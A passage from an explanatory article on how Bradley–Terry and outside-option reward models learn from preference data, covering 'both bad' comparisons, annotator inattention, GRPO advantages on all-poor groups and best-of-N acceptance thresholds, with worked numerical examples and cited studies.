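Neither version measures agreement on whether a message is acceptable. Two annotators who rate a message 4 and 5 disagree on the scale but would both pass it, so agreement on a pass-or-fail verdict could be much higher than 44.2%.

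*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by converting both kinds of label into rankings. Annotators judged aesthetic quality either by comparing items or by scoring them one at a time. Individual rankings from comparisons had correlations of 0.777 to 0.923 with the group's ranking, against 0.714 to 0.870 for rankings from scores, so comparisons were only slightly more consistent. The scores differed far more in level than in order, with annotators' averages running from 2.30 to 3.65. With a pass mark of 3, the strictest annotator would fail the average item and the most lenient would pass it, even if they ranked every item identically.

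Agreement also depends on which differences count as disagreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave the same label only 44.0% of the time, but gave labels that didn't contradict each other 90.0% of the time, because most disagreements were between a tie and a preference. A "both bad" button creates the same problem. If one annotator labels the train pair "A is better" and another labels it "both bad", a standard calculation counts a disagreement, although both statements are true. On a two-step form, both annotators could choose A in the first step, and any disagreement would appear only in the second, showing that they apply different standards.

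## What does a Bradley–Terry reward model learn from a choice between two poor responses?

A reward model trained on relative choices receives only the label "A is better" for the train pair, even if every annotator would call both answers unacceptable. It learns by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the scores conflict more with the annotator's choice. In the Bradley–Terry model, the loss on one pair is

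loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where log is the natural logarithm.

### Why the label carries no information about acceptability

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of −1 and B a score of −2. A leads by 1, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability p = σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. The gradient determines how training changes the two scores:

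∂loss/∂r(chosen) = −(1 − p)

∂loss/∂r(rejected) = +(1 − p)

Gradient descent raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected response's score. The gradient on each score has magnitude 1 − p = 0.269, where p is the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice. The magnitude is smaller when the chosen response has a larger lead (0.007 for a lead of 5) and larger when the model has the order wrong (0.731 if B leads by 1).

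Suppose the model gives two correct answers scores of 4 and 3, and an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one. The lead is again 1, so the loss is again 0.313 and the push 0.269. The calculation uses only the difference between the scores, so it is the same whether the responses are good or bad.

The loss pushes A's score up and B's score down by the same amount, which doesn't change the pair's average score. If a model stored a separate score for each response and started them all at zero, A would end up with a positive score even though it is wrong.

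The constant that a developer can add to all scores without changing any predictions doesn't even have to be the same for every prompt. If we add an amount c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x, it cancels in the difference:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a question about a train's journey time, and subtracting 50 from the score of every poem about autumn, would leave the loss on every label unchanged. A developer who blocks all responses that score below zero might therefore block excellent poems and allow answers that give wrong journey times.

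In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues formally analyse this problem for comparisons between trajectories, which are sequences of actions from a starting state. A reward function is partially identifiable if even unlimited data couldn't distinguish it from some other reward functions. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and people compare trajectories from different starting states, unlimited data determine the total reward of every trajectory up to a single shared constant. In preference data, the prompt is the starting state and annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant.

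Whether the constant c(x) matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N sampling returns the same response whatever c(x) is, but a developer who wants to withhold unacceptable responses needs to know it. In Skalse and colleagues' analysis, the constant disappears when people can also compare a trajectory with an empty one, whose reward is zero by definition. An outside option can fix the scores for a prompt in a similar way.

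The data determine the size of the reward gap between two responses if annotators sometimes disagree. If 73% of them prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is 1, and if 88% do, it is 2. If everyone prefers A, the data determine only the order, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The gap therefore measures agreement among annotators, and it can be larger between two wrong answers than between two correct ones. Almost everyone would choose A over B, although both are wrong, while two correct answers might split annotators 60 to 40, for a gap of only 0.41.

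### Groups of responses that nobody compared with each other

Suppose annotators also see two correct answers to the train question. Response C gives 2 h 35 min with clear working, and Response D gives the same time with clumsy working. 88% prefer A to B and 73% prefer C to D, so A should lead B by 2 and C should lead D by 1. If annotators make no other comparisons, both sets of scores below fit the data perfectly:

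| Response | Correct answers score higher | Wrong answers score higher |
|---|---|---|
| C (correct, clear) | 6 | −4 |
| D (correct, clumsy) | 5 | −5 |
| A (wrong by 10 minutes) | 2 | 2 |
| B (wrong by 50 minutes) | 0 | 0 |

An assistant trained on the scores in the last column would learn to answer incorrectly, even though those scores agree with every label. More comparisons between A and B, or between C and D, wouldn't help.

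A comparison between the groups links their scores. If 95% of annotators prefer D to A, then D should lead A by 2.94, which puts D at 4.94 and C at 5.94. The scores now predict that 99.7% of annotators would prefer C to B, a pair that nobody has judged. All four responses now share the same unknown amount c(x). Pairing A with a corrected version of itself would provide the same kind of link.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a result consistent with this example. If a Bradley–Terry model can represent the annotators' preferences, training on enough data recovers them, but only for pairs that appear in the data. They also define connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the comparisons the reward model will later make. Their bound on the error in the learned gaps is inversely proportional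 to connectivity.

When every response has a separate score, connectivity is the Fiedler value, a number from graph theory. It is zero if no comparison links two groups of responses, as when only A–B and C–D are compared. The chain of comparisons B–A–D–C makes it positive. Spreading the same number of labels evenly over all six pairs makes it 3.4 times as large as the chain does, which lowers the error bound by the same factor.

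Real preference datasets consist almost entirely of unlinked pairs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that annotators typically compare each response only once, so N responses yield about N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take on the order of N log N comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model works well for ranking chatbots on Chatbot Arena, where each chatbot took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, but a reward model needs some other way to connect its pairs.

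### How a reward model fills the gaps

A neural reward model computes each score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the features of the prompt and response. One label can therefore change the scores of many responses, including answers to prompts that no annotator has seen. Sun, Shen and Ton prove that such a model can recover the true scores up to an additive constant if the scores vary smoothly with the embedding and there are enough comparisons across the embedding space. If every comparison is between poor responses, the model has to extrapolate to score good ones.

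To see what it can and can't learn from poor responses, take a reward model that adds up weighted features:

r = w₁ × (shows its working) + w₂ × (is correct)

A shows its working and B doesn't, so the label "A is better" raises w₁. Neither answer is correct, so w₂ cancels in the difference, and no number of pairs of wrong answers would change it. A single comparison between D and A would change w₂, because only D is correct.

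The model learns to reward responses that show their working, which is useful because working helps the user at every level of quality. It lets the user find the mistake in a wrong answer or check a correct one. A reward model trained only on the comparison of A and B would rightly score C above a bare "2 h 35 min".

The same process can produce wrong scores when a feature improves bad answers but worsens good ones. Suppose two responses to the train question are "3 h 25 min" and "somewhere between two and four hours". Neither is acceptable, but the vague one is less likely to make the user miss a connection, so annotators prefer it. A reward model that learns to favor vagueness may score "a couple of hours or so" above "2 h 35 min".

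Length can cause the same problem. A one-sentence wrong explanation usually contains fewer errors than a four-paragraph one, so annotators have reason to prefer it. If the reward model extends this preference for short answers to correct explanations, it will give higher scores to those that leave out steps the user needs.

A flexible neural network can represent the rule that vagueness helps only when the exact answer would be wrong. But learning this rule requires comparisons among good responses as well as bad ones, and embeddings that distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Pairs of wrong answers alone are equally consistent with the simpler rule that vague answers are better.

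Pukdee and colleagues ran a simulation that comes close to testing this. They created 16 items with known scores and trained a small neural network on pairs of them, varying how strongly the sampling favored low or high scores. The chosen and rejected items came from nearly the same distribution, so almost every pair consisted of two low-scoring items at one extreme and two high-scoring items at the other. Connectivity was low at both extremes, and when connectivity was low, accuracy on pairs from the whole range was consistently poor. The simulation has no standard of acceptability, so "low-scoring" means only near the bottom of the 16 items.

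They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of these, UltraFeedback, a broad set of instructions and responses. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82.2% of the test pairs correctly. A model trained on another dataset, SHP, reached 78.4%, and models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasize safety, reached 74.0% and 74.8%. Much of what a reward model learns therefore carries over to other kinds of comparison, but some is lost. None of these datasets contains only poor responses, and the test labels came from another reward model, so the figures don't show how much would carry over from bad responses to good ones.

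### How the choice of responses shapes the scores

A weak assistant produces mostly poor responses, which affects the scores even if annotators never make a mistake. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out how. They considered a developer who samples N responses to a prompt, takes the best as the chosen response and draws the rejected response separately from the same assistant. They prove that with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training recovers

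r(x, y) = log [P_best(y) / P_base(y)] + c(x)

P_base(y) is the probability that the assistant produces response y in one attempt, and P_best(y) is the probability that y comes out as the best of N. If every individual response is rare, this simplifies to

r(x, y) ≈ (N − 1) × log F(y) + a constant for the prompt

where F(y) is the share of the assistant's responses that are no better than y. The score therefore depends on how a response ranks among the assistant's other responses, and it changes if the developer samples from a different assistant.

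Suppose a developer uses N = 4 and can sample from a weak or a strong assistant. The percentiles below are invented, and the gaps follow from the formula:

| | Weak assistant, mostly poor responses | Strong assistant, mostly good responses |
|---|---|---|
| Percentiles of B, A, D and C | 30, 90, 97, 99 | 5, 10, 50, 90 |
| Gap between A and B (both wrong) | 3.30 | 2.08 |
| Gap between D and A (correct and wrong) | 0.22 | 4.83 |
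| Gap between C and D (both correct) | 0.06 | 1.76 |

With the weak assistant, the reward model clearly separates the two wrong answers but barely separates the correct ones. It also gives the correct answer D only a 56% chance of beating the wrong answer A, compared with 99% with the strong assistant. This is because few of the weak assistant's responses fall between A and D. Pukdee and colleagues call the share of responses that fall between two answers the "between mass" and show that a larger between mass makes the gap grow faster with N.

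The order is still right in both columns, and the theorem guarantees this for unlimited data. With a realistic number of labels, every learned gap contains some error, and an error of 0.3 could reverse the order of D and A with the weak assistant but not with the strong one.

The formula assumes that the rejected response comes from a separate draw and that the judge is never wrong. Developers more often take both responses from the same N samples. The better one then wins every time, so the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, and no finite scores minimize it. For models with bounded scores, the result gets closer to the formula as N grows, so the formula is only a rough guide for ordinary pairs, where N is 2.

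Poor responses can help in this analysis, because the best mixture of responses depends on which comparisons the reward model will be used for. Pukdee and colleagues varied the mixture in three datasets, using an existing reward model's scores to identify low-scoring responses. On PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy improved most when they added low-scoring responses and fell substantially when they added high-scoring ones. They explain that the test pairs compare harmful responses with acceptable ones, and that mediocre responses fall between the two. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding high-scoring responses lowered accuracy because the useful comparisons were between correct solutions and plausible wrong ones. For the train question, this would favor a mixture with many near misses like A over one full of wild guesses or perfect answers.

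A developer can also sample more responses per prompt. If a tenth of an assistant's responses are acceptable, both responses in a pair are unacceptable 81% of the time, but all of 16 responses are unacceptable only 19% of the time. On UltraFeedback prompts, a reward model trained on 2,048 labels with 16 responses per prompt was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 labels with two responses per prompt. Sampling 16 responses required twice as many generated responses in total, though, and it also requires finding the best of the 16, which a reward model did in the experiment.

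### When annotators pick at random

All of this assumes that annotators compare bad responses as carefully as good ones. They may not, and without a tie option they have to pick one anyway.

Random picks shrink the learned reward gap. Suppose 88% of attentive annotators prefer A to B, which corresponds to a gap of 2. If half of all annotators pick at random instead, A is chosen 69% of the time, and the gap falls to 0.80. With that many random picks, the gap could never exceed 1.10, because even if every attentive annotator preferred A, it would be chosen only 75% of the time. If everyone picks at random, the gap is zero.

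Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the loss of information for annotators who see some pairs as tied and choose between them at random. They use an extension of the Bradley–Terry model with a parameter θ. When θ is 1, there are no ties, and larger values make ties more common. If Δ is the true gap, the learned gap is

Δ + log [(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))]

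The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so it pulls the learned gap toward zero. For a true gap of 1 and θ = 5, annotators see a tie 58% of the time, and the learned gap is 0.58. The formula applies to pairs of any quality. It matters most for both-bad pairs if annotators find them especially hard to separate, which Liu and colleagues didn't test. (They had no human data with ties and used language models to label them.)

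Shrinkage leaves the order of the responses intact on average, but it makes the order more expensive to learn. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models an annotator's choice as

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the gap the annotator would see after careful thought, β is how attentive they are, and η is any tendency to choose A for other reasons. When the gap is small, the number of labels needed to find out which response is better is proportional to 1/β², so annotators who are half as attentive must supply about four times as many labels.

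An even split among annotators can mean that two responses are equally bad, or that one is much worse and nobody looked closely enough to notice. A Bradley–Terry model assigns a reward gap near zero in both cases, and Xing proves that using a larger model or collecting more labels of the same kind can't distinguish them.

Decision times might help show how close a choice was. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, Xing found that they took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A labeling platform could easily record such times, but comparing bars is much simpler than comparing proofs. An annotator who picks at random may also be quick, so a short time doesn't always mean an easy choice.

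### When annotators follow a surface cue

Annotators who skim may favor the shorter response, or the one with neater formatting, because these features are easy to see. In Xing's equation, this habit appears in η, and unlike random choices, it can reverse the order of the two responses. Suppose careful annotators favor A by 2 in log-odds, but hurried annotators give only a quarter of full attention and have a preference for brevity that adds 1 in favor of B, which shows no working. The log-odds of choosing A are then 0.25 × 2 − 1 = −0.5, so 62% of hurried annotators choose B.

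If the annotators' preference for brevity is consistent, the Bradley–Terry model can fit it exactly. Each response's score is then its real quality, scaled down by the annotators' inattention, plus a bonus for being short. The fit looks as good as it would with careful annotators, and collecting more labels makes the estimate of the bonus more precise but doesn't remove it.

A cue learned from both-bad pairs can also affect pairs that annotators compared carefully. The reward model computes scores from shared features, so if it learns to favor brevity in both-bad pairs, it can raise the scores of short answers everywhere. Careful comparisons between good responses counteract this, and the result depends on how many pairs of each kind there are.

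Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even without a cue. Suppose annotators compare a nearly correct answer, a poor one and a hopeless one equally often. They skim the pairs that include the nearly correct answer, so it wins only 60% of the time against each of the others. They read the other pair closely, and the poor answer beats the hopeless one 88% of the time. The majority is right about all three pairs, yet Xing shows that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank the poor answer first, because its one large win outweighs the nearly correct answer's two narrow ones.

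### What happens when the scores train an assistant

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The assistant writes several responses to the same prompt, and each receives a score. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, the method then compares each response with its own group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. Suppose all four responses in a group are bad, with scores of −2, −1, −2 and −3. The mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the response that scored −1 has an advantage of +1.41. Scores of 8, 9, 8 and 7 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes c(x).

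In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identify this as a flaw when the task has a correct answer. A failed response receives a positive advantage whenever it is less bad than its group's average. They write that this is common early in training and on difficult tasks, where most attempts fail. If one of the responses that scored −2 or −3 above had been good, with a score of 3, the mean would have risen above −1 and the least bad response would have had a negative advantage.

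Reinforcing a bad response is useful if it makes a better one more likely. If A is the least bad answer in its group, training makes the assistant more likely to count from hour to hour, as A does. Some later attempts will use the same method and add up correctly. If the reward model scores these higher, they raise the group mean above A's score, A's advantage becomes negative, and training starts to remove the wrong total it reinforced earlier.

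*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) explains that GRPO applies a response's advantage to all of its tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time). At first, then, GRPO still reinforces A's mistaken addition along with its sensible method. Only comparison with better attempts can separate the two.

Learning to give the least bad response can also fail to bring an assistant closer to the correct one. "Somewhere between two and four hours" involves no calculation, so learning to say it doesn't help the assistant reach 2 h 35 min. As the vague answer becomes more common, the correct one becomes rarer. If 1 in 100 responses is correct, a group of eight contains at least one correct response 7.7% of the time. If the share falls to 1 in 1,000, this happens only 0.8% of the time, and the other groups contain no correct response to compare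 with the vague one.

The outcome is worse if the reward model prefers the bad answer to the correct one, which can happen when no comparison has linked the two. In an example from *TRUER* (2026), 18 of 32 responses share the same wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 are wrong in other ways. A majority vote sets the reward, so the 18 receive 1 and the rest receive 0. GRPO then gives the popular wrong answer an advantage of +0.88 and the correct one −1.13. Each update makes the wrong majority larger and the correct answer harder to recover. A reward model that had learned the wrong gap between A and D would have the same effect.

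Dividing by the standard deviation creates another problem for both-bad groups. Scores of −2.01, −2.00, −2.01 and −2.02 also give the best response an advantage of +1.41. If annotators picked at random between bad responses, the reward model will have learned tiny gaps between those responses, and the division puts these gaps on the same scale as large ones. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar effect in a recommendation system, where one person's vote could count as much as the votes of all 40 people. The researchers call this effect a worst case. One of their training runs became unstable, but another worked once they controlled for length.

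When responses differ little in true quality, errors in their scores can also determine which ones training reinforces. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that subtracting the group mean doesn't remove independent random errors from the scores. If a response is truly 0.1 better than the average of its group of four, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, its advantage has the wrong sign 28% of the time.

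Garg and colleagues propose modifying GRPO to compare each response's reward with the group mean or a minimum score for correctness, whichever is higher. With a minimum of 0 and no division by the standard deviation, the four bad responses have advantages of −2, −1, −2 and −3. Training then makes all of them less likely, with the smallest reduction for the least bad one. Once the group mean passes the minimum, the method works like standard GRPO, and good responses are compared with one another.

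Making every response in a group less likely can help train an assistant, even though it doesn't show the assistant what to write instead. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) analyzes a method that gives each correct response an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one −1. It proves that training on groups with only incorrect responses raises the probability of a correct answer on average, because the probability removed from wrong answers moves to other answers. Under ordinary GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1, such groups would have no effect, because all the rewards are equal.

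Garg and colleagues trained a language model to rate solutions to coding or mathematics problems. Models trained with the minimum did better on the subject they hadn't trained on than models trained with ordinary GRPO. A sensible minimum is easier to choose for these tasks because the ratings can be checked against correct answers. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no such reference point, because c(x) can put all of a prompt's responses above or below any minimum.

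## How can a reward model learn what is good enough as well as what is better?

The Bradley–Terry formula allows only two outcomes, a win for A or a win for B, so it can't represent a "both bad" vote. A developer who collects such votes has to drop them, change the formula, or convert them into wins and losses, as leaderboards usually do.

### Counting "both bad" as half a win

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked the public to compare assistants that AI agents had trained. Of the 1,291 votes that passed their checks, 159 were ties and 129 were "both are bad". To rate the assistants, they counted a vote for A as 1, a vote for B as 0, and a tie or a "both are bad" vote as ½. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model in the same way as Arena.ai, the leaderboard that grew out of Chatbot Arena.

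Half wins pull the two ratings together. Suppose voters choose A 60 times, B 20 times and "both are bad" 20 times. A wins 75% of the votes that have a winner, which is a lead of 191 points on these leaderboards' scale. Half wins give A 70 out of 100, which cuts its lead to 147 points. If 60 of the 100 votes are "both are bad", its lead is only 70 points, even though A still wins 75% of the votes that have a winner.

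The ratings also don't show whether the responses were acceptable. If the 20 draws had been ties between excellent answers, A would still lead by 147 points. If voters reject more responses over time, as Chen and colleagues found, the gaps between ratings on a leaderboard will narrow even when voters' preferences haven't changed.

Users of the leaderboard noticed this too. In *Human level representation?*, a thread that ehalit started on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, they found that the rating code gave a tie and a "both bad" vote the same value. One suggestion was to count "both bad" as a loss for both models against a hypothetical perfect AI, and to list that AI's rating with the others.

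### Adding the option to reject both responses

Rho and Lee added a competitor of this kind to a reward model in October 2025. They call it the outside option, a term from the economist Daniel McFadden's models of how people choose between products.

In their model, each response to a prompt x has an underlying quality q, and the option to reject everything has a value C(x), the annotator's threshold for that prompt. The annotator perceives each of these with some random error and picks whichever seems highest. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail), the probability of choosing A from a pair is

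P(A) = exp(q(A)) / [exp(C(x)) + exp(q(A)) + exp(q(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(C(x)), and writing R for q − C(x), gives

P(A) = exp(R(A)) / [1 + exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

P(neither) = 1 / [1 + exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), because the outside option now has a score of zero. Each additional response adds one term to the sum.

Suppose the two wrong answers to the train question have scores of −1 and −2, and two correct answers have scores of 4 and 3:

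| Scores | Better response chosen | Worse response chosen | Neither chosen | Better response's share when annotators choose one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −2 (both wrong) | 24% | 9% | 67% | 73% |
| 4 and 3 (both correct) | 72% | 27% | 1% | 73% |

A Bradley–Terry model uses only the last column, which is the same for both pairs. The scores in the second row are each 5 higher than those in the first. That shift has no effect in a Bradley–Terry model, but it matters here because the outside option's score stays at zero. The share of annotators who choose neither therefore differs between the two pairs.

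### What the sign of a score means

The formulas also give the score directly:

R(A) = log [P(A) / P(neither)]

A positive score means that annotators would choose A more often than they would reject everything. If they saw A alone, they would accept it with probability σ(R(A)), which is 27% for a score of −1 and 98% for a score of 4. A developer can therefore withhold every response that scores below zero, and the rule means the same thing for train times as for poems. (The cost models that some developers train for safety also give zero a fixed meaning.)

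The sign of the score reflects what annotators accept, which may be incorrect. If most of them don't check the sum in the train answer, 2 h 45 min will get a positive score.

In Rho and Lee's model, two responses of equal quality can get scores with different signs because annotators are stricter on some prompts than on others. Suppose A and a slightly clumsy poem both have a quality of 2, but the threshold is 3 for the train question and 1 for the poem. Subtracting the threshold from the quality gives scores of −1 and +1. The model learns only these differences, so a low score could mean either that the response is poor or that the annotators are demanding. A developer who only wants to know whether to send the response doesn't need to know which.

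The zero point depends on how often annotators choose "neither", so the developer mustn't change that proportion. Engineers often resample a dataset when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose annotators choose "neither" 60% of the time and each of the two responses 20% of the time, and an engineer resamples the data so that each outcome makes up a third. By a formula that Rho and Lee take from econometrics, every score then shifts by

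log(0.333/0.2) − log(0.333/0.6) = 1.10

Response A's score rises from −1 to 0.10, so a wrong answer becomes "acceptable". Rho and Lee advise against any resampling, though their formula implies that a developer who kept a record of the original proportions could subtract the shift. In the extreme case, deleting all the "neither" labels, as Nvidia did, makes the shift infinite, so nothing ties the scores to zero any more.

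They suggest using the proportion to assess the assistant. If annotators reject nearly everything, the assistant probably needs more SFT on good responses. If they reject almost nothing, the outside option adds little and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model may be enough.

### Keeping the order of two rejected responses

Like a "both bad" button, the outside option doesn't record which response was less bad. The two-step form does, and the outside-option model can use the extra answer. Rho and Lee didn't try this, but it follows from their assumptions. With independent Gumbel errors, which response seems better doesn't depend on whether either of them beats the outside option, so

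P(A is better, neither is acceptable) = σ(R(A) − R(B)) × P(neither)

For scores of −1 and −2, the chance that A is better and neither is acceptable is 0.73 × 0.67, or 49%. The chance that B is better and neither is acceptable is 18%, and the two add up to the 67% in the table.

The label affects training in quite different ways depending on what it records. The pushes below are the gradients on the two scores, starting from −1 and −2:

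| What the annotator records | Push on A's score | Push on B's score |
|---|---|---|
| A is better (Bradley–Terry) | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| A, when "neither" was available | +0.76 | −0.09 |
| Neither, with no preference | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| A is better, neither is acceptable | +0.02 | −0.36 |

The Bradley–Terry label raises the score of a wrong answer. A bare "neither" label lowers both scores, but it lowers A's more because the model had given A a higher probability of being accepted. A's lead therefore shrinks. The two-step label barely changes A's score and lowers B's. If the model had wrongly scored A at 4 and B at 3, the two-step label would lower both scores and still widen the gap.

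### Best-of-N sampling when every response is poor

Best-of-N sampling always returns a response, even if all N are bad. With an outside-option reward model, the developer can withhold the winner if its score is below zero. But the reward model makes mistakes, and best-of-N sampling favors responses whose scores are too high. Suppose every response to a hard prompt is unacceptable, and the reward model wrongly gives a positive score to 5% of such responses. If the mistakes are independent, at least one of 32 responses gets a positive score 81% of the time, and an unacceptable response is sent. Rho and Lee call this a false acceptance, and argue that on hard prompts it becomes more likely as N grows.

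To test this, Rho and Lee used a task in which an acceptable response is a positive film review. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, on 10,000 positive reviews, then gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and had it continue each one twice. A program, rather than people, labeled the pairs. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the outside option got a score of 0. The program added Gumbel noise to all three scores and recorded which option had the highest result. Rho and Lee trained the reward model on 10,000 of these labels.

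The number of responses that the reward model scored as positive but the classifier labeled negative rose from 104 with one response per prompt to 210 with the best of 32. The average response improved over the same range, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed the problem.

Rho and Lee's remedy splits the 32 responses into batches and checks the best response so far after each batch. If that response's score passes a threshold, the assistant stops and sends it. They set the thresholds in two ways.

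The stricter version, called an alignment guardrail, raises the threshold as the number of responses grows. They collected prompts on which the reward model gave almost no response a positive score (at most one in 150, by their test). They then set each threshold so that the best of N responses to such a prompt passes it no more often than a single response passes zero. If 95% of single responses score below zero, the threshold for 32 responses is the score that 99.84% of single responses fall below. In the experiment, the thresholds rose from 0.26 for 4 responses to 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

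The faster version, an inference accelerator, keeps the threshold at zero and stops as soon as a batch contains a response above it. Both versions did best with two batches of 16:

| | Best of 32, threshold 0 | Guardrail | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable responses turned down | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Share of unacceptable responses approved | 54% | 16% | 54% |
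| Share of acceptable responses approved | 95% | 66% | 95% |

The guardrail reduced false acceptances by 70%. The accelerator cut the average time per prompt from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, or by 23%, with slightly more false acceptances than before. (Rho and Lee's full counts, which also include the responses that the reward model judged correctly, add up to 2,000 for each method, although they describe a test on 1,000 prompts. The percentages are therefore safer to use than the counts.)

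Rho and Lee emphasize that the guardrail barely lowered the average quality of the responses, from 0.486 to 0.466, but it also turned down a third of the acceptable ones. A company that passes those cases to human staff would pay for a lot of unnecessary work.

All three columns use the same outside-option reward model, so the 70% reduction came from a stricter threshold. The experiment doesn't compare the outside option with a Bradley–Terry model with its own threshold. At the natural threshold of zero, more than half of the unacceptable winners scored above zero, so the sign of a score did not reliably indicate whether a response selected by best-of-N sampling was acceptable.

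The simulated labels also make the test easier in some ways than real annotation. The program chose among the options exactly as the reward model's formula assumes, so the experiment can't show whether people choose like that. The outside option was worth 0 on every prompt, so the experiment didn't test a threshold that varies by prompt. In another way the labels made the test harder, because the noise was large compared with the scores, which only ran from −1 to 1. Given two completely negative continuations, the simulated annotator would still accept one of them 42% of the time, and careful people might give less noisy labels.

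### An imaginary bad chatbot

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a related approach, training language models on up to 1.5 million votes from real Chatbot Arena users. Their model predicts from the prompt alone how well each of 130 chatbots will answer it, and gives each chatbot a coefficient that works like a score.

Frick and colleagues needed a formula with four outcomes, one for each of Arena's voting buttons. They started from the Rao–Kupper model, a 1967 extension of Bradley–Terry that allows ties, and added an imaginary "bad" chatbot with a coefficient of zero. They call the result the grounded Rao–Kupper model. If a and b are the exponentials of the two chatbots' coefficients, then

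P(A) = a / (a + λb + 1)

P(B) = b / (b + λa + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + a + b)

and a tie has the remaining probability. The number λ is at least 1 and depends on the prompt. When it equals 1, ties never happen and the formula is the same as Rho and Lee's. Larger values turn some of the wins into ties. With λ = 2, the earlier scores give:

| Coefficients | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
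| −1 and −2 | 22% | 7% | 4% | 67% |
| 4 and 3 | 57% | 15% | 26% | 1% |

Voters call the good pair a tie far more often than the bad pair, although the difference between the coefficients is the same in both pairs. Half-win coding would treat the 26% and the 67% as the same kind of vote. In this model, a tie mostly suggests that both answers were good, and a "both are bad" vote lowers both coefficients.

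A coefficient is therefore meaningful on its own. Frick and colleagues use the sigmoid function to convert it to a percentage, which they treat as a rough measure of reliability, or how often a chatbot's answer would meet a voter's minimum standard. By this measure, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini was about as reliable as its reasoning model o1 at writing suspenseful horror stories, but less reliable at arithmetic. A ranking can show that o1 is better at arithmetic, but not whether the smaller model is good enough for the job.

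Frick and colleagues also used the model as a router, which sends each prompt to the chatbot with the highest coefficient. In January 2025, their best router scored 1389 on Chatbot Arena, against 1364 for the strongest single chatbot it could choose. This is good evidence that predictions for individual prompts are useful. We can't infer much from it about the "both are bad" votes, because a router needs only the order of the chatbots, and Frick and colleagues don't report how the same router would have done without those votes.

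The coefficients describe chatbots rather than responses. If every chatbot has a negative coefficient on a prompt, a company could send the question to a person instead. But if a usually reliable chatbot gives a wrong total of 2 h 45 min, the model can't detect the error, because the answer isn't part of its input.

### Joining separate ratings to preferences

A developer can also get an absolute score by asking annotators to rate each response and training a regression reward model to predict those ratings. Training penalizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, so the model's scores keep the meaning of the rating scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* was an early test of whether this reduces accuracy. Wang and colleagues could run the test because they had both ratings and preferences for the same responses.

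They trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which the reward model has to give the chosen response the higher score:

| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, with stronger preferences weighted more | 92.7 |
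| Regression first, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

The regression model chose the better response about as well as the best model trained only on preferences, and a model trained on both kinds of data did slightly better. Extrapolating from the first stage of training to the second then raised the combined model's score to 94.1, the highest on the benchmark in October 2024.

The combined model didn't keep the rating scale it started from. The regression model's scores stayed mostly between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, but the combined model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.65. Its last stage of training used the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so all the scores can shift together without affecting the loss. RewardBench doesn't penalize this, because it tests only which response scores higher. Wang and colleagues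 therefore recommend regression models for filtering data by a fixed threshold, and Bradley–Terry models only for filtering by rank. A developer who wants scores that show both which response is better and whether it is good enough would have to keep the ratings in the loss until the end of training.

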